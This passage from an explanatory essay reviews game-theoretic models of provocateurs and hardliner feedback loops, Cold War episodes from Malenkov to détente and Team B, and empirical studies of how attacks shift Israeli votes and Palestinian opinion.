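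When war would be very destructive, actions are substitutes, because a state that expects a challenge would rather give way than make a rival claim. The prospect of a more destructive war can also make challenges more common, since the challenger expects a bigger concession. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this is why Khrushchev was willing to help the Cuban revolution. But their result assumes that a dovish state can always avoid war by conceding. They note that if states fear a surprise attack that leads straight to war, actions could be complements even when war would be very destructive. So we can't tell which version of the model fits two rivals just from knowing that they have nuclear weapons, and researchers have had to look for the answer in data, mostly from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

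### The provocateur

The 2012 article adds a third player, an extremist in state A who knows A's decision maker's cost. The extremist can only send a message, which both sides hear. Everyone knows that a hawkish extremist, or provocateur, wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. One of the article's examples is the September 2000 visit by Ariel Sharon, then leader of Israel's opposition, to the Temple Mount, a site in Jerusalem sacred to Muslims and Jews.

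If actions are strategic complements, there is an equilibrium in which both sides heed such a message, even though the sender is openly biased and A's leader already knows everything the sender knows.

A provocation alarms B, which the provocateur would rather avoid, so it is worth sending only if it changes what A does. A very hawkish leader would act aggressively without it, and a very dovish one would not respond to it. Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) that the best target is a leader who is "dovish, but not so dovish that he won't respond". With *m* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.8, the provocateur sends the message when the leader's cost is between about 0.55 and 0.68.

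B understands this and infers from the message that A is about to turn hawkish. B therefore acts hawkishly unless it is a committed dove, so the chance that B acts hawkishly is 80 per cent. Given that chance, A's leader acts hawkishly if the cost of doing so is at most 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.68. Each side correctly expects the other to react.

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorists can always be defeated, because their victims can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. Baliga and Sjöström answer that neither side gains by being the only one to ignore the message. The two sides could try to agree to ignore it, but each wants the other to be dovish, whatever it plans to do itself, so an appeal for calm is not evidence of peaceful plans.

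Domestic politics can make restraint even harder. A leader who does not respond may look weak, as Jimmy Carter did during the Iranian hostage crisis before he lost the 1980 election. Baliga and Sjöström add to their model a political reward for answering a provocation with force. If the reward is larger than *d* − *m*, and some technical conditions hold, the model no longer has an equilibrium in which the two sides ignore the provocateur.

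The provocateur does harm even by staying silent, because B infers from the silence that A's leader is not one of the waverers worth provoking. Those waverers would have been dovish without a provocateur, so once B rules them out, A's leader seems more likely to act hawkishly. In the example, B acts hawkishly 58 per cent of the time after silence, compared with 50 per cent if there is no provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

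Every type of decision maker on both sides would therefore be better off without the provocateur. Even A's most committed hawks, who share the provocateur's aims, lose out because they face a hawkish rival more often. The provocateur benefits only when A's leader has a cost between 0.5 and 0.68 and so becomes hawkish instead of dovish. In all other cases A's leader acts as before, and only the rival becomes tougher.

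A provocateur who does not know what their own leader intends takes a bigger risk. When tension is low, a provocation may make the rival more hawkish without influencing the leader. When tension is high, the provocateur has less to lose because the rival is likely to be hawkish anyway. The theory also implies that a provocation is weak evidence that the leader of the provocateur's state is not a committed hawk, since the provocateur would otherwise have no reason to act. Baliga and Sjöström apply this reasoning to militant attacks on India.

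If actions are strategic substitutes, provocateurs lose their power, because alarming the rival would make their own leader back down. A pacifist can influence events instead by holding a peace rally, which signals that A will give way. B becomes tougher, and A's leader, who would otherwise have been hawkish, does give way. The overall effect on peace is unclear, but A always ends up worse off and B better off. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "dovish extremist action cannot work", but in the published model that holds only for strategic complements.

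### Provocateurs on both sides

Baliga and Sjöström found that hardliners in rival states do not always make things worse together than either group would alone. When they added a second provocateur, in state B, to their model, they concluded that the chance of peace might fall or rise.

The reason is that the second provocateur also gives A's leader information. A provocateur acting alone can make A's leader fear that B will be hawkish unless its leader is a committed dove. If B has a provocateur who stays silent, A's leader learns that B's leader is not a waverer either. This rules out some kinds of leader who might have turned hawkish, so B looks a little less dangerous, and the most dovish of A's waverers can no longer be frightened into acting.

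The table gives the results for the worked example.

| | A acts hawkishly | B acts hawkishly | Both act dovishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One, in state A | 68% | 61% | 13% |
| One in each state | 68% | 68% | 11% |

With these numbers, adding a second provocateur makes peace slightly less likely. A different distribution of costs can make peace more likely with two provocateurs than with one, but it is always less likely with two than with none. Two groups of hardliners therefore do not necessarily double the danger.

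In this model B is harmed when it reacts to a provocation. Malis (2025), in the conference presentation *Collusion Among Adversaries*, asks why a foreign leader would ever want to be provoked. In Malis's model, a leader wants conflict but needs support at home, such as from voters, a legislature or a civilian government. These people will back a fight only if they think the enemy will attack anyway. The leader sends the enemy a hostile message, which may be private. The enemy cannot tell whether the leader is bluffing and would rather prepare early than be caught unready, so it mobilises. The people at home see this and support the leader, even though they know the leader probably provoked the mobilisation.

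Malis calls this collusion because the two leaders jointly change what the audience does, and the first gains political support while the second gains a head start. They need not like each other or make any agreement. His examples include the Ems Dispatch of 1870, a telegram that the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited to insult France. Bismarck wanted the smaller German states to unite behind Prussia, and France chose to fight before Prussia grew stronger. Another example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, when North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer after covert American raids. Congress then authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force.

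The method failed in a third case. Malis argues that the South Korean government of Yoon Suk Yeol tried to provoke an attack from North Korea in 2024, partly by flying drones that dropped propaganda leaflets. The North did not mobilise. When Yoon declared martial law that December, the public saw no foreign threat and overwhelmingly rejected the declaration. The three cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Malis does not compare them with similar crises without a provocation.

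The two theories differ on whether the absence of provocation reassures an enemy. In Malis's model, leaders who do not want a fight send a reassuring message instead of a provocative one, and the enemy can believe it because leaders who do want a fight send the provocative one. If all types of leader are equally likely, peace is more common when leaders can send messages than when they cannot. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the provocateur stays silent when the leader is very hawkish as well as when the leader is very dovish, so silence is not reassuring.

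### Traps and cycles

Baliga and Sjöström's players meet only once, so their game cannot show how long a conflict lasts. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) studies two groups that meet repeatedly and take turns to move first. Each group is either normal, meaning it prefers peace with a peaceful rival, or bad, meaning it is always hawkish. Occasionally, a group misreads a peaceful move as a hostile one. How the conflict then develops depends on whether the other group can see the mistake.

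Two normal groups eventually settle into peace if each can tell when the other has misread its peaceful move. The group that made the move then knows why the reply was hostile, does not take the reply as proof of bad intentions, and keeps trying until the other side reads the move correctly.

If mistakes are private, the groups can become permanently hostile. Suppose A makes a peaceful move, but B misreads it as hostile and is hostile in the next round. A does not know about the mistake and takes B's hostility as a sign that B is bad. A then turns hostile, which confirms what B already believed. If one hostile signal is alarming enough, neither group ever trusts the other enough to try peace again, although both would have preferred it.

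The third possibility is a cycle, which arises if mistakes are private and each generation remembers only the other side's latest move. People then know that they are in a conflict but not how it began. An old conflict is weaker evidence about the enemy than a new one, because it has had more chances to start by accident.

Suppose a group at first sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is bad, and that groups misread 5 per cent of peaceful moves. One hostile signal in the first round raises the estimate to 69 per cent. If the groups have had ten rounds in which a mistake could have started the conflict, the same signal raises it to only 22 per cent. Eventually the estimate is low enough for a normal group to risk a peaceful move, and peace returns until the next mistake.

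To end the cycles of conflict, mistakes have to become rarer and initial mistrust has to fall too. If groups misread only 1 per cent of peaceful moves, conflicts start less often, but a hostile signal is stronger evidence, and it takes about 51 rounds for the estimate to fall to 22 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the share of time spent in conflict does not shrink to zero even as mistakes become extremely rare. Their historical example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and 1902, and another from 1948 until hardline leaders arranged to share power in 1957.

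Reassurance can help in this setting, but its effect depends on who hears it. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) let the groups in the short-memory model send costly private messages of peace. The messages made conflicts less likely to start but did not change how long they lasted. When the messages could leak, a publicly known success could lock in peace and a publicly known failure could lock in distrust.

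### What the model leaves out

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the players in their 2012 game could be voters choosing between hawkish and dovish parties. On that reading, voters in each country elect hawks because they expect voters in the other country to do the same. This is close to the hardliner feedback loop, but the game itself has no elections, so nobody in it gains or loses office because of what the rival did.

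Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, had already modelled leaders who can lose power. In the model's full democracies, the typical voter wants the leader to be peaceful towards a peaceful rival and tough towards a hostile one. In limited democracies, leaders fall only if they are dovish when the rival is hawkish, so they always have a reason to be tough. Dictators can ignore public opinion. In data for 1816 to 2000, Baliga and colleagues found that limited democracies were more aggressive than other states, including dictatorships. As their surroundings grew more hostile, aggression rose faster in full democracies than in other states, as a feedback loop through elections would require. But the countries differ in many other ways, and these patterns don't show whether foreign hardliners caused any particular election result.

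Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite more direct evidence from a 2014 study by DellaVigna and colleagues. In the late 2000s, some Croatian villages could pick up Serbian radio, which carried nationalist programmes meant for Serbs. People in those villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. In an experiment, hearing the same stations also increased anti-Serb feeling among Croatian students. Speech that nationalists in one country aimed at their own public helped nationalists in another win votes. This supports the middle of the four-step test but not the last step, because the results do not show whether Serbian nationalists then cited the Croatian vote.

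The game is also played only once. The steps from 0.2 to 0.32 and 0.392 occur in the players' reasoning, before anyone acts. A real loop takes months or years, during which a government can watch how its rival responds and change course. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's groups do meet repeatedly, but each is permanently normal or bad, so events in one round cannot bring hardliners to power in a normal group later.

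Finally, everyone in the 2012 game knows who the provocateur is and what they want. Real governments often have to guess whether a hostile act came from a rival's leader or from a faction. Baliga and Sjöström give an example from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a former US defence official. In January 1965, American naval patrols returned to the Gulf of Tonkin with orders to provoke an attack, and the North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the highest levels of the US government had approved them. Baliga and Sjöström think such confusion gives provocateurs extra power.

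## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1953 to 1979

Soviet and American leaders, unlike the players in the conflict game, could lose office because of what their rival did. In *Perpetuating the Cold War*, Richter (1992) examines three periods in which a leader on at least one side tried and failed to ease the conflict. He argues that each time, one country's toughness undermined the attempt by helping hardliners in the other.

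His explanation begins with each government telling its own people that the enemy understood only strength. Armed forces, ministries and party officials came to depend on that belief for their funding and status, and ambitious politicians could use it against anyone who questioned it. A leader who proposed concessions had to show that the other side would return them, while opponents didn't have to prove their case. Leaders rarely had such evidence, because their counterparts on the other side were under the same pressure.

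This picture of the enemy had taken hold by 1950, partly through speeches meant for audiences at home. In February 1946 Stalin warned that the Soviet Union must be ready for another war within fifteen years, which helped him justify a return to the harsh discipline of the 1930s. Most American officials understood that he was addressing a Soviet audience, but some called the speech a "declaration of World War III". President Harry Truman then needed money from a Republican Congress to support Greece, Turkey and Western Europe, and he exaggerated the communist threat to get it. His opponents later used the same language to accuse the Democrats of losing China to communism in 1949.

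### Malenkov and Dulles, 1953 to 1955

When Stalin died in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became head of the government and, for a year, the most influential Soviet leader. In August he called for more investment in consumer goods and argued that nuclear weapons obliged both superpowers to settle their disputes. He also thought conciliation would weaken the West. NATO's members were quarrelling even when tension was high, he said, so the alliance would collapse once tension eased. His opponents included Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the Communist Party, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin. Bulganin replied that the country must not "rely on the humanity of the imperialists".

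At first Malenkov had some evidence for his view. Winston Churchill, who was prime minister again, wanted a summit, and President Dwight Eisenhower had given a speech about peace that Malenkov could quote. But in December 1953 the Western powers made clear that they would not give up West German membership of NATO, even in return for a united Germany. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer communist aggression "with a great capacity to retaliate instantly".

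On 12 March 1954 Malenkov said that another world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing for the Cold War International History Project (1994), note that the day before, news had broken of emergency evacuations after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. Leading Soviet nuclear physicists were drafting a similar warning, which Malenkov may have known about. But party doctrine held that a world war would destroy only capitalism. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked Malenkov at a party meeting in April, and he withdrew the statement. He now said that the imperialists "openly proclaim" a policy of strength. In the same month Khrushchev publicly described Dulles as "drunk with rage and malice".

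There is therefore good documentary evidence that Dulles made a threat and that Malenkov's rivals cited it, which are the first two steps of the test. It is harder to show that they gained power by citing it. The party's Central Committee removed Malenkov as head of government in January 1955, and the Wilson Center's *Uncorrected Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) contains the decree, which Khrushchev read aloud a week later. Most of the charges were domestic. The committee accused Malenkov of running the government badly, neglecting agriculture, courting popularity and staying too close to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom his colleagues had arrested in 1953. It also condemned his remark about civilisation, arguing that such talk helped enemies who relied on "atomic blackmail", but the decree does not mention Dulles.

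One foreign-policy charge concerned events before Dulles's speech. In the spring of 1953 Malenkov and Beria had wanted to stop building socialism in East Germany, which might have led to a united and neutral German state. Nearly all their colleagues had opposed them. In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev said he had worried at the time that if Churchill came to Moscow, Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender". Churchill was offering talks, so a friendlier West would not necessarily have made Malenkov's position safer.

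Khrushchev connected the dispute over consumer goods to defence, although it also looks like a purely domestic explanation for Malenkov's fall. A week before the committee's decision, Shepilov (1955), in *The Party General Line and Vulgarizers of Marxism*, denounced economists who wanted to put consumer goods ahead of heavy industry. Khrushchev told party members that heavy industry had produced the country's artillery, aircraft and nuclear weapons. A hostile America made that argument more persuasive, though nobody could measure by how much.

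Richter concedes that Malenkov "might have failed no matter what the United States had done", but thinks American policy sped up his decline by giving his opponents "a club with which to beat him". The records support that claim better than they would support the stronger claim that Dulles brought Malenkov down.

By the Geneva summit of July 1955, Khrushchev had abandoned his hard line on nuclear war and shown that he shared Malenkov's view of the danger. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok cannot tell whether Khrushchev had earlier attacked Malenkov out of conviction or only to discredit a rival.

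Dulles, too, was more flexible in private than in public. In October 1953 he said that negotiations could not reduce tension if the Americans expected to gain "all the advantage". But he and Eisenhower needed the support of hardline Republicans such as Senator Joseph McCarthy. They also wanted to limit military spending, and tough talk about nuclear retaliation helped them resist the armed forces' demands for more. American hardliners thus helped produce the threat that Khrushchev quoted. There is less evidence that Soviet hardliners strengthened American hawks in turn. Molotov took a tougher line on Germany in February 1954, but Richter gives no example of American hawks citing it, or Malenkov's fall, to strengthen their position.

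### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963 to 1964

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce the danger of war, and both faced the kind of domestic opposition that Kennedy described to Norman Cousins. Hawks in each country took the crisis as proof that firmness worked. Most Americans credited the outcome to Kennedy's resolve and gave little weight to his willingness to bargain. In Moscow, Mikhail Suslov, the party's leading ideologist, said the imperialists had "backed down" in the face of socialist strength. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, said in February 1963 that there was no sign the Americans had abandoned "a policy of war".

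Kennedy and Khrushchev hoped to ban all nuclear tests, which required a way to check for secret explosions. In November 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He seems to have based the number on a conversation between a Soviet scientist and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner had said an offer of three would restart serious talks. He reportedly added that Kennedy would reply with eight to ten and might later come down to about five. Khrushchev, however, apparently believed three would be enough for a final agreement.

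Kennedy asked for eight inspections. Wiesner urged him to soften his position, but Kennedy thought Congress would reject a lower number without guarantees about how the inspections would work. Khrushchev told Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three only with great difficulty, that he had been "made to look foolish", and that it would not happen again. A misunderstanding between two scientists had led Khrushchev to make a concession that failed, and his critics could use it against him.

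Cousins reported this frustration to Kennedy in the spring of 1963 and urged him to make a speech about ending the Cold War. The historian Peter Kuznick writes in his American University article *Norman Cousins* that Cousins also supplied a draft. Kennedy's closest advisers developed the speech without consulting the CIA, the State Department or the military chiefs. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Cold War and not to see "only a distorted and desperate view of the other side". Khrushchev called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

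Within days, Khrushchev agreed to a more limited treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. It needed no inspections on Soviet soil. By then Kennedy could not have got a complete ban through the Senate. Opponents of a complete ban included General Curtis LeMay, the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat. Even to get the limited treaty ratified, Kennedy had to make concessions to such critics, including a promise of faster underground testing. He also dropped Khrushchev's proposal for a non-aggression pact in Europe, which he thought would complicate ratification.

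The treaty still helped Khrushchev. In December 1963 he announced cuts in troops and in the official defence budget. But the United States kept deploying long-range missiles, although it already had far more than the Soviet Union, and it expanded its military role in South Vietnam. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and others boasted of their country's superiority, and in February 1964 Malinovskii used the boasts to argue that America's leaders lacked realism. That month the United States also began a secret campaign of harassment against North Vietnam. The campaign weakened Khrushchev's claim that Moscow did not need to send direct military aid in local wars because Soviet missiles would deter American intervention.

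In July Khrushchev himself cited foreign tensions as a reason to strengthen Soviet defences. But he still sent his son-in-law to West Germany to arrange a summit, reduced Soviet commitments to North Vietnam and North Korea, and seemed to be preparing another attempt to cut the defence budget. His colleagues removed him from power in October.

In this episode, too, a hardliner cited a threat, but Khrushchev's fall is poor evidence that citing it brought power. Richter thinks foreign policy was probably not decisive, because Khrushchev's attempts to improve the economy had already alienated almost every important part of the Soviet elite. Soviet policy after his fall is better evidence. The new leaders denounced appeasement, reaffirmed their support for North Vietnam and stopped discussing unilateral defence cuts, though they still disagreed about how much to spend. A few months later, the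 United States took over much of the fighting in Vietnam. This strengthened the group around Leonid Brezhnev, which wanted larger conventional forces and more support for revolutionary movements abroad.

President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy, had domestic reasons for escalating. He later recalled fearing that a communist victory in South Vietnam would start an endless national debate and "shatter my presidency". He remembered how the loss of China had damaged Truman and helped McCarthy. American hawks could therefore influence Johnson merely because he expected them to attack him.

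An earlier sequence comes closer to a complete loop. From 1958 Khrushchev threatened the Western position in Berlin, partly to show that a small nuclear force could protect Soviet interests and that he could safely cut the army. The threats confirmed American fears, damaged Eisenhower's efforts to restrain military spending and helped bring about a larger build-up under Kennedy. Khrushchev then placed missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that build-up, and his defeat gave Soviet hawks a new argument for more missiles. But Khrushchev began the sequence wanting to spend less on conventional forces, so it fits the ordinary spiral model at least as well as a loop between hardliners.

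### Détente, 1972 to 1979

By the early 1970s the Berlin Wall had made the division of Europe more stable, and both sides had so many warheads that neither could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Brezhnev wanted Western technology and feared an alliance between the United States and China. In the United States, the Vietnam War had made voters less willing to pay for the rivalry. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles, and they then negotiated a further treaty, SALT II. This relaxation of tension was called détente.

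The two governments described détente to their publics in incompatible ways. Soviet leaders presented it as a victory for Soviet strength that left them free to support allies in the developing world. President Richard Nixon and his chief foreign policy adviser, Henry Kissinger, presented it as a way to overcome the Cold War on American terms. When Moscow helped bring Cuban troops to Angola in 1975, American critics could say that détente had encouraged aggression. By the 1976 election, President Gerald Ford was avoiding any mention of it.

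Senator Jackson had already shown how a hardliner could spoil a concession by the other side. Nixon had agreed to normal American trade terms for Soviet goods, but in 1974 Congress passed an amendment by Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik that required Moscow to change its emigration policy openly first. Soviet officials indicated privately that they would comply if they could do so quietly, and Richter thinks Brezhnev very likely insisted on this. Jackson boasted publicly about the concession and made more demands. Moscow then repudiated the trade agreement. Nikolai Podgorny, another senior Soviet leader, protested that Soviet sovereignty would never be a matter for "public bargaining", which Raymond Garthoff took as an indirect criticism of Brezhnev.

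A similar exchange followed in 1977. In January Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union would not seek nuclear superiority, a statement that many in the Soviet military disliked. In March the new American president, Jimmy Carter, proposed that Moscow cut its heavy land-based missiles by half, without a matching cut in existing American forces. Carter had designed the plan partly to satisfy Jackson, whose opposition could block a treaty in the Senate. He also announced it before Soviet officials had time to study it, and they dismissed it as propaganda. The talks stopped for six months. When Carter returned to terms that Ford and Brezhnev had worked out in 1974, he appeared to be giving in to Soviet demands. Jackson and the Committee on the Present Danger, a conservative pressure group, opposed him.

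These exchanges show that American hardliners could influence policy and that their influence provoked protests in Moscow, but not that Soviet hardliners gained power. Richter found no convincing evidence that the events of 1977 seriously weakened Brezhnev, who remained dominant throughout the decade. The Soviet side therefore does not meet the third step of the test.

### Team B

In the United States, Soviet actions did help hawks. The best-known example is a 1976 review of secret intelligence. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed that official estimates had understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons, and it asked Ford to let outside experts examine the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year. The outside experts became known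 as Team B, although there were three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

Richard Pipes led the team on objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Paul Wolfowitz, a future deputy defence secretary, and General Daniel Graham attended in August. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had helped write the 1950 policy paper calling for a massive American military build-up.

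The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes an outside review as legitimate and the technical teams' contributions as useful. But it criticizes the team on objectives for representing only one part of expert opinion, which made its outcome "predetermined". The intelligence agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate opponents. People also cast the agencies as doves, although their staff held a wide range of views. Someone then leaked details to the press, where they appeared in one-sided form. The committee did not judge which side had estimated Soviet power correctly.

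Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the review a cover for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He said the leaks were part of a series that people were using to justify new weapons. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, argues that some of the habits Team B criticised, such as looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, still distort American assessments of rivals.

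Team B gained less immediate power than its fame suggests. The hawks got access to secret data, and leaks brought their views to the public. But the senators rejected a newspaper's report that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". Carter won the election that November and later abolished the advisory board that had asked for the review. The senators' inquiry dealt with procedure in Washington, so it does not show whether Soviet hardliners cited Team B at home. Without evidence that they did, the affair shows Soviet weapons helping American hawks, but not the full loop in which those hawks also strengthen Soviet hardliners.

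### The case against the loop

Some historians and defence analysts reject the idea that American firmness drove Soviet behaviour. Kyle Balzer makes this case in an essay in Heinrichs, Tully and colleagues' *Relearning Escalation Dynamics to Win the New Cold War*. Balzer disputes McNamara's 1967 claim that a nuclear build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions" on the other. McNamara believed American restraint could slow the Soviet programme, and had held back a heavy missile and a new bomber. American forces levelled off in the mid-1960s, but Soviet nuclear forces grew nearly sixfold between 1965 and 1980.

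Balzer attributes this growth partly to a Soviet belief that superiority brought political advantages, but mainly to the defence industry. A former Soviet general staff officer recalled that factories made what they wanted and ignored the armed forces' requests. A missile designer described "a kind of internal arms race" within the industry. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said in 1979, "when we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

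Older research also counts against a simple spiral in weapons. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites a classified study that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, completed in 1973. The study found that each side responded to the other slowly and irregularly, and in ways too varied for one theory to explain. A Pentagon history finished in 1981 reached a similar conclusion. The 2023 paper accepts that states react to one another, but denies that this is the main influence on what they build. It adds that relations improved during détente while the Soviet arsenal was growing. The paper also argues against limits on current American nuclear programmes, which is a reason to check its choice of examples. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) calls action and reaction a staple of the competition, most evident in missile defences and in missiles with several warheads.

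Given this evidence, American restraint alone probably would not have stopped the Soviet build-up in the 1970s. It is weaker evidence against the claim that earlier American actions had helped to start the build-up. Soon after the Cuban crisis, the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov told an American diplomat that his country would never again face a four-to-one disadvantage in missiles. Programmes begun for that reason could have continued for years after the United States slowed down. Brown's remark about what happened when the United States cut back can't show what the Soviet Union would have built if there had been no American lead to overcome.

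The power of the Soviet defence industry is a more serious problem for the idea that each side's hardliners strengthened the other's. Weapons makers with a stake in tension are hardliners of a kind, and their influence fits Richter's account of institutions that depended on having an enemy. But if they built missiles whatever the Americans did, their influence did not come from American threats. The Soviet effect on American hardliners is easier to see. In Balzer's own history, the Soviet build-up discredited McNamara's policy and helped those who wanted new American weapons.

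The hawks may simply have been right. Soviet leaders had threatened Berlin, put missiles in Cuba, aided allies in Angola and Ethiopia, and from 1976 deployed new missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. Richter accepts that even Eisenhower's nuclear policy was partly a reasonable response to Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Brown worked for a president who wanted arms control, yet he concluded from the evidence that restraint had failed, which suggests that a moderate government would also have adopted part of the hawks' programme.

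Hawks sometimes gained support without a new danger. In the autumn of 1979 Senator Frank Church, a Democrat with a dovish record, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba and called its presence unacceptable. The brigade had been there since 1962 and broke no agreement. Church faced a difficult election, and a conservative group had targeted him. Carter first agreed that the brigade was unacceptable and then accepted it, which strengthened the opponents of SALT II. Détente had already lost most of its American support when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, so the invasion does not explain why the policy failed, although it made the hawks' warnings much easier to believe.

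## Israelis and Palestinians: the loop measured

The Cold War records show hardliners quoting one another, but rarely show how much power they gained by doing so. The conflict between Israelis and Palestinians provides better evidence of this, even though the Palestinians have no fully independent state. Israelis vote often, and officials publish the results for each locality. Pollsters regularly ask Palestinians which faction they support. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, has recorded the date, place and circumstances of deaths on both sides. Researchers can therefore compare a town that suffered an attack with the same town at other times, and with towns that were not attacked.

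Ariel Sharon's election as Israeli prime minister in February 2001 shows why such comparisons are necessary. He had visited the Temple Mount in September 2000, just before the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising in which more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis had died by January 2005. This sequence is consistent with a feedback loop, but the right might have won without the uprising because peace talks had already collapsed in the summer of 2000.

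### Attacks and the Israeli vote

In *On Terrorism and Electoral Outcomes* (2004), Berrebi and Klor used a model of reputation to predict that support for Israel's right would rise after periods of heavy terrorism and fall after calm ones, and that terrorism would be more frequent when the left governs. They tested both predictions against data on attacks in Israel and the occupied territories between 1990 and 2003. Opinion polls strongly supported the prediction about voters. Attacks also followed the predicted pattern under three of the four governments in the period, rising under the left and falling under the right. In the published version, *On terrorism and electoral outcomes* (2006), they count only three governments to which the theory applies and report strong support from all three.

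The result about governments fits poorly with the idea of a loop, which implies that a hawkish victory should bring more violence from the other side. An Israeli hawk could cite it as evidence that firmness works. But three or four governments are a very small sample, and a wave of attacks may help to elect the right and then subside for reasons unrelated to the new government. Berrebi and Klor used statistical methods that allow for the effect of attacks on elections, but no method can make up for so few changes of government.

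National polls also make it hard to separate the effect of terrorism from that of other news, so *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2008) compared localities. An attack within three months of an election raised the right's local share of the combined right and left vote by 1.35 percentage points, enough to matter in a country where the two blocs are almost equal. Deaths from an attack also influenced voters in other localities.

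However, militants choose where and when to strike, and may take politics into account. If they preferred places where the right was already gaining, their attacks would appear to cause a swing that would have happened anyway. Hlavac (2010), in *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)*, suggested improvements to how the study handled this problem.

Militants in Gaza have fired rockets at southern Israel since 2001, and the rockets' range grew over the years. Which towns came within range depended on engineering rather than on how residents voted, so comparing towns inside and outside it helps separate the effect of the threat from residents' existing politics. Getmansky and Zeitzoff made this comparison for national elections in *Terrorism and voting* (2014). The right's share of the vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher within range, and they concluded that the mere threat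 of an attack changes votes.

Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, reached a different conclusion about threats. Elster used property damage claims to measure the severity of rocket fire in each locality, for elections between 1999 and 2015. A thousand extra claims raised the vote share of right-wing parties by about 4 points. Recent attacks had a larger effect, and so did a locality's first attack. But the swing came from places that rockets had hit, and living under threat did not explain it. This disagreement matters for other rivalries because hostile states threaten each other far more often than they strike. If Elster is right, missile tests may move far fewer votes than missile strikes.

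Votes for right-wing parties do not always mean a tougher policy. Gould and Klor, in *Does Terrorism Work?*, studied Israeli attitudes from 1988 to 2006 and found that local attacks made people more willing to give up territory and accept a Palestinian state, and less likely to call themselves right-wing. The effect was especially strong in groups that traditionally lean right. Beyond a certain level of violence, further attacks did less to soften opinion and could harden it.

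Gould and Klor reconcile this with the election results by showing that right-wing parties moved left, so people could vote for the right and still favour concessions. Sharon's government withdrew Israeli settlers and troops from Gaza in 2005. An attack can therefore help a hawkish party at the polls while the party's policy softens.

The swing also occurs outside Israel. *Terror attacks and election outcomes in Europe* (2022) covers 393 parliamentary elections in 39 countries between 1970 and 2017. Nationalist parties tended to do better when terrorists had struck shortly before the vote.

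### Palestinian opinion after Israeli violence

Israeli commanders and Palestinian militants expected force to have opposite effects. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, Israel's military chief of staff, defined victory as getting Palestinians to accept deeply that violence would not defeat Israel. Marwan Barghouti had led an armed group affiliated with Fatah, the more moderate of the two main Palestinian factions. He said Israel's policy of assassination "just raises the level of hatred between the two peoples".

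*The Struggle for Palestinian Hearts and Minds* (Jaeger, Klor and colleagues, 2008) tested both views with polls that Bir Zeit University conducted between November 2000 and February 2007. For each poll, the university surveyed 1,200 people in the West Bank, Jerusalem and Gaza. In many of the polls, it asked whether they supported further negotiations with Israel, which faction they supported, or both. Fatah accepted the goal of two states in principle, while Hamas, the largest radical faction, rejected it. On average, 30 per cent of respondents supported Fatah, 22 per cent Hamas and 29 per cent no faction. Seventy-two per cent of Fatah's supporters favoured negotiations, compared with 48 per cent of Hamas's.

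The researchers matched each answer to the number of recent deaths in the respondent's district. They controlled for unemployment, wages, border closures and lasting differences between districts, since a district that had always held harsher views might also see more violence.

In the first month, ten extra Palestinian deaths in a district reduced support for negotiations by 2.4 percentage points and support for Fatah by 1.5 points. These changes are small for such a large increase in deaths, since the average district had 2.26 Palestinian deaths in the four weeks before a poll. By the second month the effect was no longer statistically significant, and by the third it had changed direction. In their 2012 published version, Jaeger and colleagues again found that the shift vanished within 90 days.

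When Fatah lost support, people turned away from the factions altogether rather than to Hamas. Those who shifted were mainly people whose backgrounds already made radical views likely. Deaths in targeted killings, in which Israel singles out particular militants or leaders, affected opinion less than other deaths did.
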